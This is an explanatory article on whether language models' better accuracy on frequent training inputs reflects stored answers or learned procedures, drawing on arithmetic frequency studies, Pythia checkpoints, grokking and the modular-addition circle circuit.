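# Learned algorithms that work better on frequent inputs: telling computation from retrieval in language models

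## The frequency effect and its two explanations

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, in which a few words, names and numbers appear constantly and most appear rarely. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg in the training text of OLMo-2, a family of open models. The number of times something occurs in the training data is its training frequency. Language models often answer more accurately, or more confidently, when the things in a question or its answer have a high training frequency, and this rise is called a frequency gradient. It has two main explanations: the model may have stored answers and retained the common ones better, or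 it may have learned a real procedure that works better on material that appeared most often in training.

One example is GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a network). When asked what 24 times 18 is, it correctly answers 432, but for 23 times 18 it answers 462 instead of 414. When 23 and 24 are each multiplied by every number from 0 to 99, the model's accuracy is more than 20 percentage points higher with 24 than with 23. The number 24 is also more common than 23 in the model's training text.

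The example comes from *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, by Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022). They chose GPT-J-6B and two smaller models because EleutherAI had also released the training text, a collection of English documents called the Pile. They counted how often each integer of fewer than seven digits appeared in the Pile, and how often the terms of a problem appeared together within a window of five words. They then tested the models on eleven sets of questions. Two sets were addition and multiplication of numbers below 100. Two more replaced the operation with a "#" sign, so the model had to infer it from worked examples. The other seven asked for conversions between units of time, such as hours to minutes. Each question followed between 0 and 16 worked examples, and they averaged the results over five random choices of those examples.

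Their measure of the effect is a simple subtraction:

gap = (accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms) − (accuracy on the least frequent 10%)

With two worked examples, GPT-J-6B got 25.5% of multiplications right, and the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers was 69.2 points. It got 80.6% of additions right, with a gap of 29.2 points. The gaps grew to 87.0 points for multiplication and 44.5 for addition when frequency was measured by how often a number occurred near the correct answer. With sixteen examples, the model converted hours to minutes correctly 42.8% of the time, and the gap was 79 points when frequency was measured by how often the number occurred together with the word "hours". The exception was converting decades to years, which only requires writing a zero after the number. With eight examples, the model was right 99.6% of the time and the gap was zero.

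"Rare" is relative here. All the numbers in the arithmetic questions were among the 200 most frequent in the Pile, and even the rarest occurred millions of times.

Razeghi and colleagues assumed that a model that has learned to reason with numbers should do about as well on uncommon numbers as on common ones. The preprint, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), states that a strong correlation with the frequency of single numbers "should not happen if the model is performing reasoning". In the published version, they conclude more cautiously that the results raise the question of how far the models generalize, and that evaluators should look at the training data before they credit a model with reasoning. The paper makes no causal claim, and it does not claim that GPT-J-6B was reciting stored sums. To check for recitation, the team set aside the problems the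 model had most likely memorized and found that accuracy on the rest still rose steeply with frequency. This check is weaker than it sounds, because they identified memorized problems by high accuracy (above 85%), which would also have excluded any problems the model computed reliably.

Razeghi and colleagues also raise the rival explanation, that the model may be able to multiply but its internal representations of rarer numbers do not fit the multiplication procedure. They reply that recognizing numbers is part of reasoning with them, and that a number seen millions of times is hardly unfamiliar. The first reply settles whether to call this a failure of reasoning, but not how the model gets its right answers. The second reply counts every appearance of a number, but seeing 23 in a date or a page number gives the model little practice at multiplying by 23.

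These 2022 results came from models that are small and weak by current standards, and today's leading systems multiply two-digit numbers without trouble. But people still tend to interpret a frequency gradient as a sign of recall.

### Inside the network

Judging the rival explanation requires some knowledge of how a model processes text. A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The split differs between models. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), an account of these methods for non-experts, reports that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The network has an embedding for every token in its vocabulary, a long list of numbers that represents the token in all later processing. Training sets those numbers, so the quality of a token's embedding depends on that training.

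The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the list at every position in the text. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one position to another. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a sentence where "plays" has to connect with the name "Jordan"; an attention head can bring information about the name to the verb's position. Other parts of each layer work on one position at a time. After the last layer, the network converts the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The intermediate lists are the network's activations.

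Training repeatedly makes small changes to the network's parameters to reduce the training loss, which measures how badly the network predicts its training text. The loss at each position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, and the training loss is the average over the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so the formula favours neither a general procedure nor a stored answer.

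A circuit is the set of parts in a network, and the connections between them, that together carry out one behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it more formally as the smallest piece of the network's graph responsible for a task. They also distinguish methods that only observe a network from methods that intervene on it. The distinction matters here because a network can contain information it never uses. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means switching a part off, for instance by setting its output to zero or its average value, and checking whether the behaviour gets worse.

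Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, is more precise. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, one about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands and one about the Colosseum. The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs the second prompt normally and gets "Rome". The experimenter then runs the second prompt again, but replaces one activation at layer 20 with the one saved from the token "Tower" at that layer. The output changes to "Paris", so that activation was enough, in that context, to produce the other answer. If the output had stayed "Rome", the information that distinguishes the two prompts would have been somewhere else.

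### Retrieval and computation

Retrieval means producing an answer from a stored link between this particular input, or a near copy of it, and its answer. "Near copy" needs a limit, or retrieval could explain anything. A rewording of "24 times 18" is a near copy, and so is "18 times 24", because the same stored answer works for both. "24 times 19" is not, because the model would have to work out the difference. This limit makes it possible to show that a model is not retrieving. If it reliably solves problems that its training text never contained, either exactly or as near copies, it is not retrieving those answers.

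Computation means producing an answer by steps that apply to a whole class of inputs, through intermediate values that determine the result. The claim that a model computes an answer can also be proved wrong, for example by patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another input. Suppose a model adds 27 and 15 column by column, and one of its activations holds the carried one from 7 + 5. If we overwrite that activation with its value from a sum that has no carry, such as 21 + 13, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. If the model had only stored a link from "27 plus 15" to 42, we would have no reason to expect 32. If it still answers 42 after the patch, that activation was not determining the result as a carry would.

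Neither definition mentions accuracy. A model can retrieve without error, and it can compute badly.

Checking whether a model retrieved an answer requires knowing what was in its training text, which is hard with ordinary text. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, tested whether two early models, BERT and RoBERTa, treated "shares borders with" as a relation that holds in both directions. The better model gave 152 consistent completions and 2 inconsistent ones. It could have learned the rule, or it could have memorized the border facts, many of which probably appeared word for word in the training text. The researchers concluded that nobody could tell which explanation was right, so they ran their main experiments on artificial text in which they controlled every sentence.

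A model can also combine the two processes. To answer "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?", it needs the two areas, which it can only have stored, and then a comparison, which it can compute. Retrieval and computation can even mix within a single step. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes small models trained on four-digit addition data that included wrong answers. The models memorized the wrong answers, but their general mechanism for adding kept working, and the memorized errors depended on it. A network may change from storing to computing during training, occasionally in a sudden late jump known as grokking. A claim that a model retrieves or computes therefore needs to specify which inputs and which step it covers.

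Some answers come from neither retrieval nor computation. A model asked to compare two countries may name the more famous one because it tends to name famous countries, without having stored the comparison or computed it.

### What a gradient is evidence for

Some researchers still infer from a model's better performance on frequent inputs that it is retrieving. For example, *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) starts from findings that models do well on frequent patterns and struggle with rare formats and unusual entities, and takes these findings to suggest that memorization significantly influences what models do.

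Half of this reasoning is sound, because retrieval does work better on frequent inputs. Kassner and colleagues trained a scaled-down BERT on 800,000 random facts, some of which appeared once and others up to 100 times. Because the facts were random, no rule could have generated them, and the model had to store each one to get it right. It recalled about 80% of the facts that appeared 100 times and almost none of those that appeared fewer than 15 times.

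But the step from "retrieval produces gradients" to "this gradient comes from retrieval" is invalid, in the same way as the step from "rain wets the street" to "the street is wet, so it rained". Someone may have washed the street. How much a wet street says about rain depends on how often streets get wet without it, and the same goes for gradients. The standard way to put this is the law of likelihood, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*: evidence favours whichever of two incompatible hypotheses makes it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Here that ratio is

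LR = P(gradient | retrieval) / P(gradient | computation)

How strongly a steep frequency gradient supports retrieval depends on how many models that compute would also show one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of models that retrieve would show a gradient as steep as the one in GPT-J-6B. If only 5% of models that compute would show it, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and a person who began at even odds should end up about 95% confident in retrieval. If 60% of computing models would show it, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5, and the same person should end up at 60%. Assuming that a reasoning model does about equally well on rare numbers means guessing that the denominator is tiny, and the multiplication experiment does not measure it.

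The law compares incompatible hypotheses, but retrieval and computation can occur together. The hypotheses therefore have to be narrower, for example that most of a model's correct answers on a given set of problems come from stored links, or that most come from a general procedure. The law also needs each hypothesis to give the evidence a definite probability. "The model computes" does not, because it covers both a flawless calculator, which would show no frequency gradient, and a half-learned procedure that makes more errors on unfamiliar numbers. Retrieval should be compared with a procedure that a network learned from the same uneven text, and what such a procedure looks like is an empirical question.

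A frequency effect can persist in a model whose choices largely follow the right quantity. Chan and colleagues trained small models, of 163 million parameters, on ordinary text mixed with questions such as which of two countries has the larger area. At many points during training, they measured what best predicted the models' choices. At first it was which country the training text had mentioned more often, then the order of the two names in the question, and finally, given enough practice questions, the true areas. Even late in training, accuracy stayed higher on pairs where the correct country was also the more frequent one. The experiment does not show that the late models were computing the answers, since the training data covered all the countries and the models could have memorized the comparisons, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The larger OLMo-2 models, up to 32 billion parameters,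 went through the phases in the same order, but only the two largest reached the phase in which the true areas best predicted their choices.

*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) examined translation by Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile. The larger models translated better from languages for which the Pile contained more matching pairs of phrases, a frequency gradient based on only six languages. But the probabilities the models gave to particular phrases were not significantly related to the counts for those phrases, and the larger models produced more phrase pairs that occur nowhere in the Pile. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to skill learned from more relevant data, though they acknowledge that rising accuracy curves like these, taken alone, fit either memorization or better generalization.

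Their own terms reintroduce the inference. They define "distributional memorization" as the correlation between a model's output probabilities and frequencies in the training data, and generalization as its opposite. Under that definition, a model that computes its answers but is more confident with common material counts as memorizing. The correlation is worth measuring, but calling it memorization assumes the answer that the measurement was supposed to help find.

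## Measuring the effect: the frequency of what, with what held fixed

We can measure the training frequency of "24 times 18" in several ways. We can count how often 24 appears in the training text, how often 24 and 18 appear close together, how often the whole problem appears with its answer, or how often 432 appears for any reason. We can also count multiplication problems in general, or only those that need a carry. These counts tend to rise and fall together, but which of them should matter depends on whether the model retrieves the answer or computes it.

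### What to count

The table gives predictions for two imagined models, one that mostly retrieves and one that mostly computes but sometimes misreads a number or gets a step wrong. Each row assumes that the other counts stay the same.

| What we count | Example | If the model retrieves | If the model computes imperfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part of the input (marginal frequency) | "24" anywhere | Small effect: a misread number can lead to the wrong stored answer | Clear effect: the model misreads common numbers less often |
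| Two parts together (joint frequency) | "24" near "18" | Some effect, as a rough stand-in for the whole problem | Little or none |
| The whole question with its answer | "24 × 18 = 432" | Main effect: at a count of zero, the model can only guess | Little or none |
| The answer alone | "432" anywhere | Common answers win when the model has to guess | Common answers win when the steps leave the result in doubt |
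| The kind of task | Any multiplication | None | Clear effect: every problem gives practice in the shared steps |
| The structural class | Products that need a carry | None | Clear effect: the model gets more practice at that step |

The joint count does predict best for factual recall, which requires retrieval. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 factual relations, such as a country and its capital. For each relation, they tested whether one linear transformation could replace the model's steps from the subject (France) to the answer (Paris). They scored the transformation by how often an edit based on it changed the model's answer to a chosen alternative. In the OLMo models, this score correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appeared together, 0.66 with subject frequency, and 0.59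 with answer frequency.

For arithmetic, Razeghi and colleagues also found the widest gaps when they counted how often a number appeared together with the correct answer. Retrieval would fit this result, but a common number appears more often near other words and numbers in general, including its products. Small products are also more common than large ones and easier to compute.

One way to separate a pair from its parts is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things appear together with how often they would by chance:

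PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Suppose 24 appears in one passage in 1,000 and 18 in one in 500. By chance, both would appear in one passage in 500,000. If both appear in one in 50,000, the ratio of the observed rate to the chance rate is 10, and the PMI, using natural logarithms, is 2.3. A pair of rare numbers can have a higher PMI than a pair of common ones, so PMI does not simply measure how common the individual numbers are.

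Sometimes the relevant frequency is a form's frequency relative to that of an alternative. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) changed how often certain verbs appeared in a conventional and an unconventional construction. The resulting shift in the model's preferences correlated at 0.84 with the change in the ratio between the two constructions, but at only 0.41 with the change in raw frequency.

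The frequency of the task and the probability of the answer need separate tests. To test the first, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used ciphers that shift every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. A shift of 13 is no more complex than a shift of 2, but it is about 60 times as common in internet text because forums use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, decoded the common cipher much better. To test the second, they kept the task the same and changed how probable the correct output was. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence, and 53% when it was not. The probability of the input mattered less. When GPT-4 encoded sentences with the 13-place shift, its accuracy was 21% for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones.

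The cipher result concerns the frequency of a kind of task, so under the table's scheme it would count as evidence for computation. But a model could also store the 26 letter pairs of the common cipher and apply them to any sentence, retrieving each letter within a procedure that works on whole sentences.

### A two-by-two test

The most useful comparison varies two things separately: whether the parts of a problem are common or rare, and whether the training text contained that pair of parts as a problem. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model reads a common operand correctly 99% of the time and a rare one 90% of the time, and always gets the right answer when it has read both correctly. If the misreadings are independent, we can multiply:

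- two common operands: 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 98%
- one common and one rare: 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 89%
- two rare operands: 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%

A second model only stores answers, and happens to recall them at the same rates.

| Operands | Computing, pair seen | Computing, pair unseen | Retrieving, pair seen | Retrieving, pair unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both common | 98% | 98% | 98% | chance |
| One common, one rare | 89% | 89% | 89% | chance |
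| Both rare | 81% | 81% | 81% | chance |

Testing only seen pairs would not distinguish a model that computes from one that retrieves, because both would show the same frequency gradient. The most informative test is an unseen pair of common operands. A computing model should answer correctly, while a retrieving model should do no better than chance, which is close to zero for a multiplication and 50% for a question with two options. There are no such pairs among small numbers, but there are among larger ones. For example, 1998 and 2016 are common in text because they are years, but few texts show them multiplied together.

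A real model may store some answers and compute the rest. If it has stored a share *s* of the seen problems, and its computation works equally well on seen and unseen ones, then

accuracy on seen = *s* + (1 − *s*) × accuracy on unseen

and therefore

*s* = (accuracy on seen − accuracy on unseen) / (1 − accuracy on unseen)

With rare operands, accuracy of 92.4% on seen pairs and 81% on unseen pairs gives a share of stored answers of *s* = 0.114 / 0.19 = 0.6. The same share would raise accuracy with common operands only from 98% to 99.2%, which a test with a few hundred problems could easily miss. So common operands are best for showing that a model can compute, and rare operands are better for estimating how much it has also stored. The estimate will be too high if training on a pair also improves how the model computes that pair.

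In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test on CLIP, a type of model that matches images with captions. From two standard test sets, they picked examples whose objects had each appeared in the training data, but never all together. These new combinations made up 17% to 44% of the examples in the task of finding the image for a caption, depending on the training data. CLIP did about as well on them as on familiar combinations. Accuracy on both rose with the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies, which for two objects is the square root of their product. Wiedemer and colleagues chose this average because the probabilities should multiply if CLIP recognizes each object independently, as they do in the invented example. One weakness is that a picture of a dog, a sofa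 and a kite counts as new if the three never appeared together, even if the training data contained many pictures of dogs on sofas.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that pairing does affect CLIP's accuracy. They generated 200,000 images that each combined an object CLIP had to name with a second object, and sorted the images by the PMI of the two objects. CLIP's accuracy was 14 percentage points higher on the 5% of images with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. The gap was barely smaller for a model several times larger. The two studies can be reconciled because dividing pairs into seen and unseen puts a pair that occurred once in the same group as one that occurred a million times, while PMI measures the degree of association.

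But the images were new, so this pair effect is not evidence that CLIP stored answers. A second object can also make the first one seem more or less likely. Qu and Xie saw something similar in LLaVA, which answers questions about images and uses CLIP to process them. It tended to answer "Yes" when a question mentioned things that often occur together, whether or not that answer was correct. When joint frequency has an effect, researchers therefore also need to check that the model is not just following an association.

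### What else changes with rarity

Rare words also tend to be longer than common ones, and more of them are names, which begin with a capital letter. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, compared current tokenizers on the 10,000 most common English words and found that rarer words take more tokens. Words drawn at random from a large English dictionary database averaged 0.35 to 0.45 words per token, or between two and three tokens per word. A model may do worse on such words because it has to assemble them from pieces, even if it has seen them often enough.

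The simplest remedy is to compare only inputs that match on the variable to be held fixed. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) repeated its analysis using only words of exactly two tokens and got matching results. Another remedy is a partial correlation, which measures how two things vary together after removing what a third explains. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) applied this to 2,007 words in a spelling task. Success correlated more strongly with a word's length in letters (−0.45 with token count held fixed) than with its token count (−0.11 with length held fixed).

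A number's frequency is related to its digits. Under Benford's law, the probability that a number starts with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. *Benford's Curse* (2025) confirms a similar skew in a training corpus for OLMo. Many common numbers are also small or round, and anyone finds it easier to multiply by 10 than by 87. A fair comparison needs common and rare operands with the same number of digits and tokens, and with similar carries.

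Accuracy can also hide a frequency effect when a model makes few errors. GPT-J-6B was almost always right at converting decades to years, so its accuracy could hardly differ between frequent and rare inputs. The same problem affects tests of stronger models. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), a follow-up to *Embers of Autoregression*, found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was much less sensitive to how common a task was. The effect reappeared on harder versions of the tasks, and it also showed up in the number of tokens o1 used.

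Log-probabilities are more sensitive than accuracy. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on common inputs and 0.60 on rare ones, its accuracy can be 100% on both, while the log-probability falls from −0.01 to −0.51. This is a difference in confidence and should not be reported as a difference in correctness. Log-probabilities also reflect the output prior, the model's tendency to give common answers whatever the question. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) reduces this problem by taking the difference between a verb's log-probabilities in a grammatical and an ungrammatical context. It then measures the share of variation in this difference that word frequency explains, and treats a low share as a sign of generalization. But noise also lowers the share, and a model that computes imperfectly can have a high one.

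Scoring numerical answers can also mislead because the text "20" begins with "2", so a model about to write 20 can seem to favour the answer 2. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) avoids this by scoring each answer as a complete string, including an end marker.

The counts can also be wrong. Many developers do not release their training text, so researchers use a substitute. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, used a token's position in the tokenizer's vocabulary, because many tokenizers add the most common character sequences first. This is a rough guide, since developers often build the tokenizer from different text. Even with the right corpus, counts depend on the method. Merullo and colleagues compared counts over whole documents with counts over the exact sequences OLMo saw in training.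 The two counts agreed closely, but the document counts were slightly too high because training splits long documents and separates some pairs.

If a page containing a number once is copied a thousand times, the number's count rises by a thousand, but the model gets no new kind of practice with it. A problem counted as unseen may also have appeared in training as a near copy that the search missed. A search that splits text at spaces, like the one Razeghi and colleagues used, would miss "24×18=432", and any exact search for "24 times 18" would miss "18 times 24". Near copies are common. When Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) removed them from the Pile in *Pythia*, the dataset shrank from at least 300 billion tokens to 207 billion.

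### When the gap appears during training

The Pythia models make exact counts possible. Biderman and colleagues released 16 models, each with 154 saved versions called checkpoints, and tools to reconstruct the text each model had seen by any point in training. They repeated the addition and multiplication tests on the models trained on text with near copies removed, and counted how often each number appeared only in the text seen up to the checkpoint being tested.

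They report that a correlation between accuracy and frequency appears only after about 65,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and only in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more. Their detailed results for multiplication show a more gradual change. These are the gaps in percentage points between common and rare numbers, with four worked examples in the prompt:

| Training step | 1 billion parameters | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
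|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The two larger models already had gaps of about 30 points at step 39,000. The small models' results are also hard to interpret, because models with fewer than a billion parameters rarely got the arithmetic right. The gap cannot be larger than the accuracy on common numbers, so a model that gets nearly every problem wrong will have a small gap regardless of how it works.

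Retrieval and computation explain the growing gap about equally well. Retrieval would produce it because larger models can store more, and common problems are the first to be repeated often enough to be stored. Computation could also produce it if a procedure forms late, only in models with enough capacity, and works first on the numbers the model represents best. Under both explanations, the gap appears when the model starts to succeed and should shrink once accuracy on rare numbers approaches accuracy on common ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the timing gives little reason to prefer either.

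Biderman and colleagues saw a similar pattern on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions whose answers a model has to retrieve. Niu and colleagues found that Pythia's ability to copy random sequences of tokens also developed first on common tokens, even though those sequences could not have been in the training text. The pattern by itself therefore doesn't show that the arithmetic is retrieval. The copying gap had narrowed by steps 2,000 to 4,000, though it never closed completely. The multiplication gap was still wide at the end of training, which could mean that the models were storing answers or that they had only half learned a harder procedure.

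A better test would compare accuracy at different checkpoints on problems that had appeared equally often by then. For example, a rare problem may have appeared as often by the end of training as a more common one had halfway through. If the model only stores answers, accuracy should depend mainly on the count and little on the checkpoint. Merullo and colleagues found a similar pattern for facts. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, their linear transformations worked well once subjects and answers had appeared together about a thousand times on average, whether that happened early or late in training. If the model is learning a shared procedure, accuracy at the same count should be higher at later checkpoints, because practice on other problems helps too. This would be only moderate evidence for computation, because a model also gets better at following a question's format as it trains.

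### Phrase pairs across kinds of task

Wang and colleagues used a finer count to compare different kinds of task in Pythia. They matched phrases from each question with phrases of similar meaning from its answer, then searched the Pile for documents containing both. From the counts they estimated how strongly the training text links the two:

P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents containing both / occurrences of the question phrase

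They then checked whether Pythia gave higher probabilities to the answer phrases with stronger links. The formula divides by the count of the question phrase, so a common question phrase does not get a high score just for being common.

Performance generally rose with the number of matching pairs on trivia, translation, exam questions and school mathematics, but the link measure differed between these tasks. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation was above 0.35 for phrases of length three and grew with model size, as we would expect if larger models retrieve more facts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the correlation was stronger for questions about knowledge than for questions that needed reasoning, and it fell as the models grew. There was no significant correlation for translation or for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

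Wang and colleagues also estimated how much individual training documents had reduced the model's loss on the test questions. Documents containing both phrases had more influence than those containing only the answer phrase. The influence was greatest for trivia and smallest for translation. This supports the contrast between the tasks, though they sampled only 50 documents per question.

In a final experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the instructions given to the models, using phrases that were more common or less common in the training text. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia answered 28.7% of trivia questions correctly with the more common phrasing and 23.2% with the less common one. On GSM8K, the less common phrasing did slightly better, by at most 1.6 points in any model. Accuracy was below 8% throughout, so these results are weak evidence about how a model that can do school mathematics gets its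 answers.

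## How uneven training data makes a real algorithm uneven

A model that applies one rule to every input can still do better on inputs it has seen often, though the reason is less obvious than for a model that retrieves its answers. The clearest evidence comes from small networks trained on a single artificial task, because researchers control all of their training data and can sometimes work out exactly what they compute. Every experiment in this section uses such networks. The experiments show how training can make a procedure uneven, but not how often this happens in language models trained on ordinary text.

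### From stored answers to a rule

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the kind of network language models use, to fill in tables of modular arithmetic. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12. Each number was an arbitrary symbol with no digits, so the network could learn about a number only from the equations that contained it.

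In one experiment, a network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 and got almost all of those equations right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, its accuracy barely improved for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level. This late improvement on unseen examples is called grokking. Since *a*/*b* and *b*/*a* have different answers, the unseen half contained no near copies of the training equations, so the final network could not have been retrieving the answers.

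The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. In a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, the network needed about a quarter to a third of the entries to generalize. Near that point, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median training time by 40% to 50%. For some operations, such as *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the network memorized the entries it was trained on but never generalized in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

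### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113 and found that it learned to place the numbers around a circle and add them by adding angles.

One of its circles turns by 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6°, for each step from one number to the next. The sum 100 + 50 then works as follows:

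- The number 100 is at 100 × 44.602° = 4,460.2°, which is 140.2° after removing twelve full turns.
- The number 50 is at 2,230.1°, or 70.1° after removing six full turns.
- Together they make 210.3°.
- The number 37 is also at 210.3°, and 37 is the right answer, because 150 − 113 = 37.

The network does not handle angles directly. The embedding of each number holds the cosine and sine of its angle, and the later parts of the network combine them using a rule from school trigonometry:

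cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

For 100 and 50 this gives (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864, which is the cosine of 210.3°. A similar rule gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum, which is 1 for a perfect match.

This circle alone barely separates 37 from 45, which is only 3.2° away and scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, which turn by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113. If all five count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets about 1.4.

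Nanda and colleagues checked this by ablation. Removing any one of the five circles from the output scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five circles lowered the loss by 70%. When they removed the parts of the activations that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. The answer depends on these intermediate values, and the same steps work for every pair of numbers, so the network is computing the answer.

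Other networks learn variants of this solution. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) used an automated method that did not assume a particular mechanism, and found rotation in three transformers trained on addition modulo 53. The rotation appeared at the moment of grokking. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows that in a simpler two-layer network, the random starting values determine which circles the network ends up using. The network's design also affects how many circles it uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier studies found many more circles in simple networks without attention than in transformers.

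Once Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they could track its growth by measuring how well the network did with only the five circles, and how well it did on its training sums without them. For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorized. The circuit then formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the loss on unseen sums stayed flat. Over the next 4,600 epochs, the network suddenly improved on unseen sums as it lost its memorized answers. Someone who tested it on new sums at epoch 9,000 would have concluded that it could only retrieve, although the general circuit was already there.

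### Why training favours one circuit over another

The network already had every training sum right by the time the circuit formed, so it is not obvious why training went on to build one. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain it by weight decay, a common addition to training that penalizes large parameters:

total loss = prediction loss + (*α*/2) × (sum of the squared parameters)

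The prediction loss can fall even when every answer is right, if the scores of the right answers rise. Higher scores usually require larger parameters, which increase the penalty. Training therefore favours the circuit that produces higher scores for the same parameter size. Varma and colleagues call this circuit more efficient.

A memorizing circuit has to store something extra for each new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A general circuit already handles new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. Once the training set passes a critical size, the general circuit becomes the more efficient of the two, but it takes longer to learn, which causes the delay before the model generalizes.

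Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. To measure how large a network's parameters must be to memorize answers, they trained networks on random answers, which no rule could produce. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger parameters to reach the same scores, while networks that used the general circuit did not. They also took networks that had already learned the rule and trained them further on a small part of the addition table. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero, and the strength of the weight decay barely affected this threshold. So a network can lose a rule it has learned if its later training data is too narrow.

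Near the critical size, a network can end training with a mixture of storing and computing. Out of 200 training runs near that size, at least six clearly settled at partial accuracy on unseen sums, including one at 83%.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete, because grokking also happens without weight decay, as it did in Power and colleagues' division experiment. Varma and colleagues suspect that some other feature of training also favours efficient circuits.

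The number of examples is also only a rough measure of how much a network can learn from a training set. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained networks on half of the sums modulo 97. The networks grokked when the sums were split at random, but not when each sum was kept with its mirror image, so that 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 were either both in the training set or both outside it. The training set was the same size in both cases.

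The likely reason is that mirror images carry little new information. A random half of the table includes at least one version of about 75% of the sums, but a mirrored half includes only 50%. This can't be the whole explanation, because the network that Nanda and colleagues trained learned the rule after seeing at least one version of only about 51% of its sums. That network had a larger table and different training settings, so the mirrored split may have made the rule much slower to learn rather than impossible.

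Network size also affects whether generalization is delayed. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measured how long transformers of different sizes took to learn modular division, and how long they took to memorize the same amount of random data. Small networks learned the rule faster than they could memorize, and generalized without delay. Larger networks memorized faster, and grokking began at about the size where memorizing became faster than learning the rule. Across ten versions of the task, this crossover size predicted the order of the sizes at which grokking began almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.988), though grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller than predicted.

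Some of the networks that generalized immediately had enough capacity to memorize the whole training set. For division modulo 113, the training half amounts to about 43,000 bits. These networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so roughly 55,000 parameters would have been enough. A network that can store the answers does not necessarily do so, and a network can learn a rule without a sudden late jump.

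The examples in all of these experiments were about equally common. With uneven data, the balance between memorizing and computing could differ across parts of a task. If only a few training examples need a particular step, such as a carry through many digits, memorizing those examples may be more efficient than learning the step.
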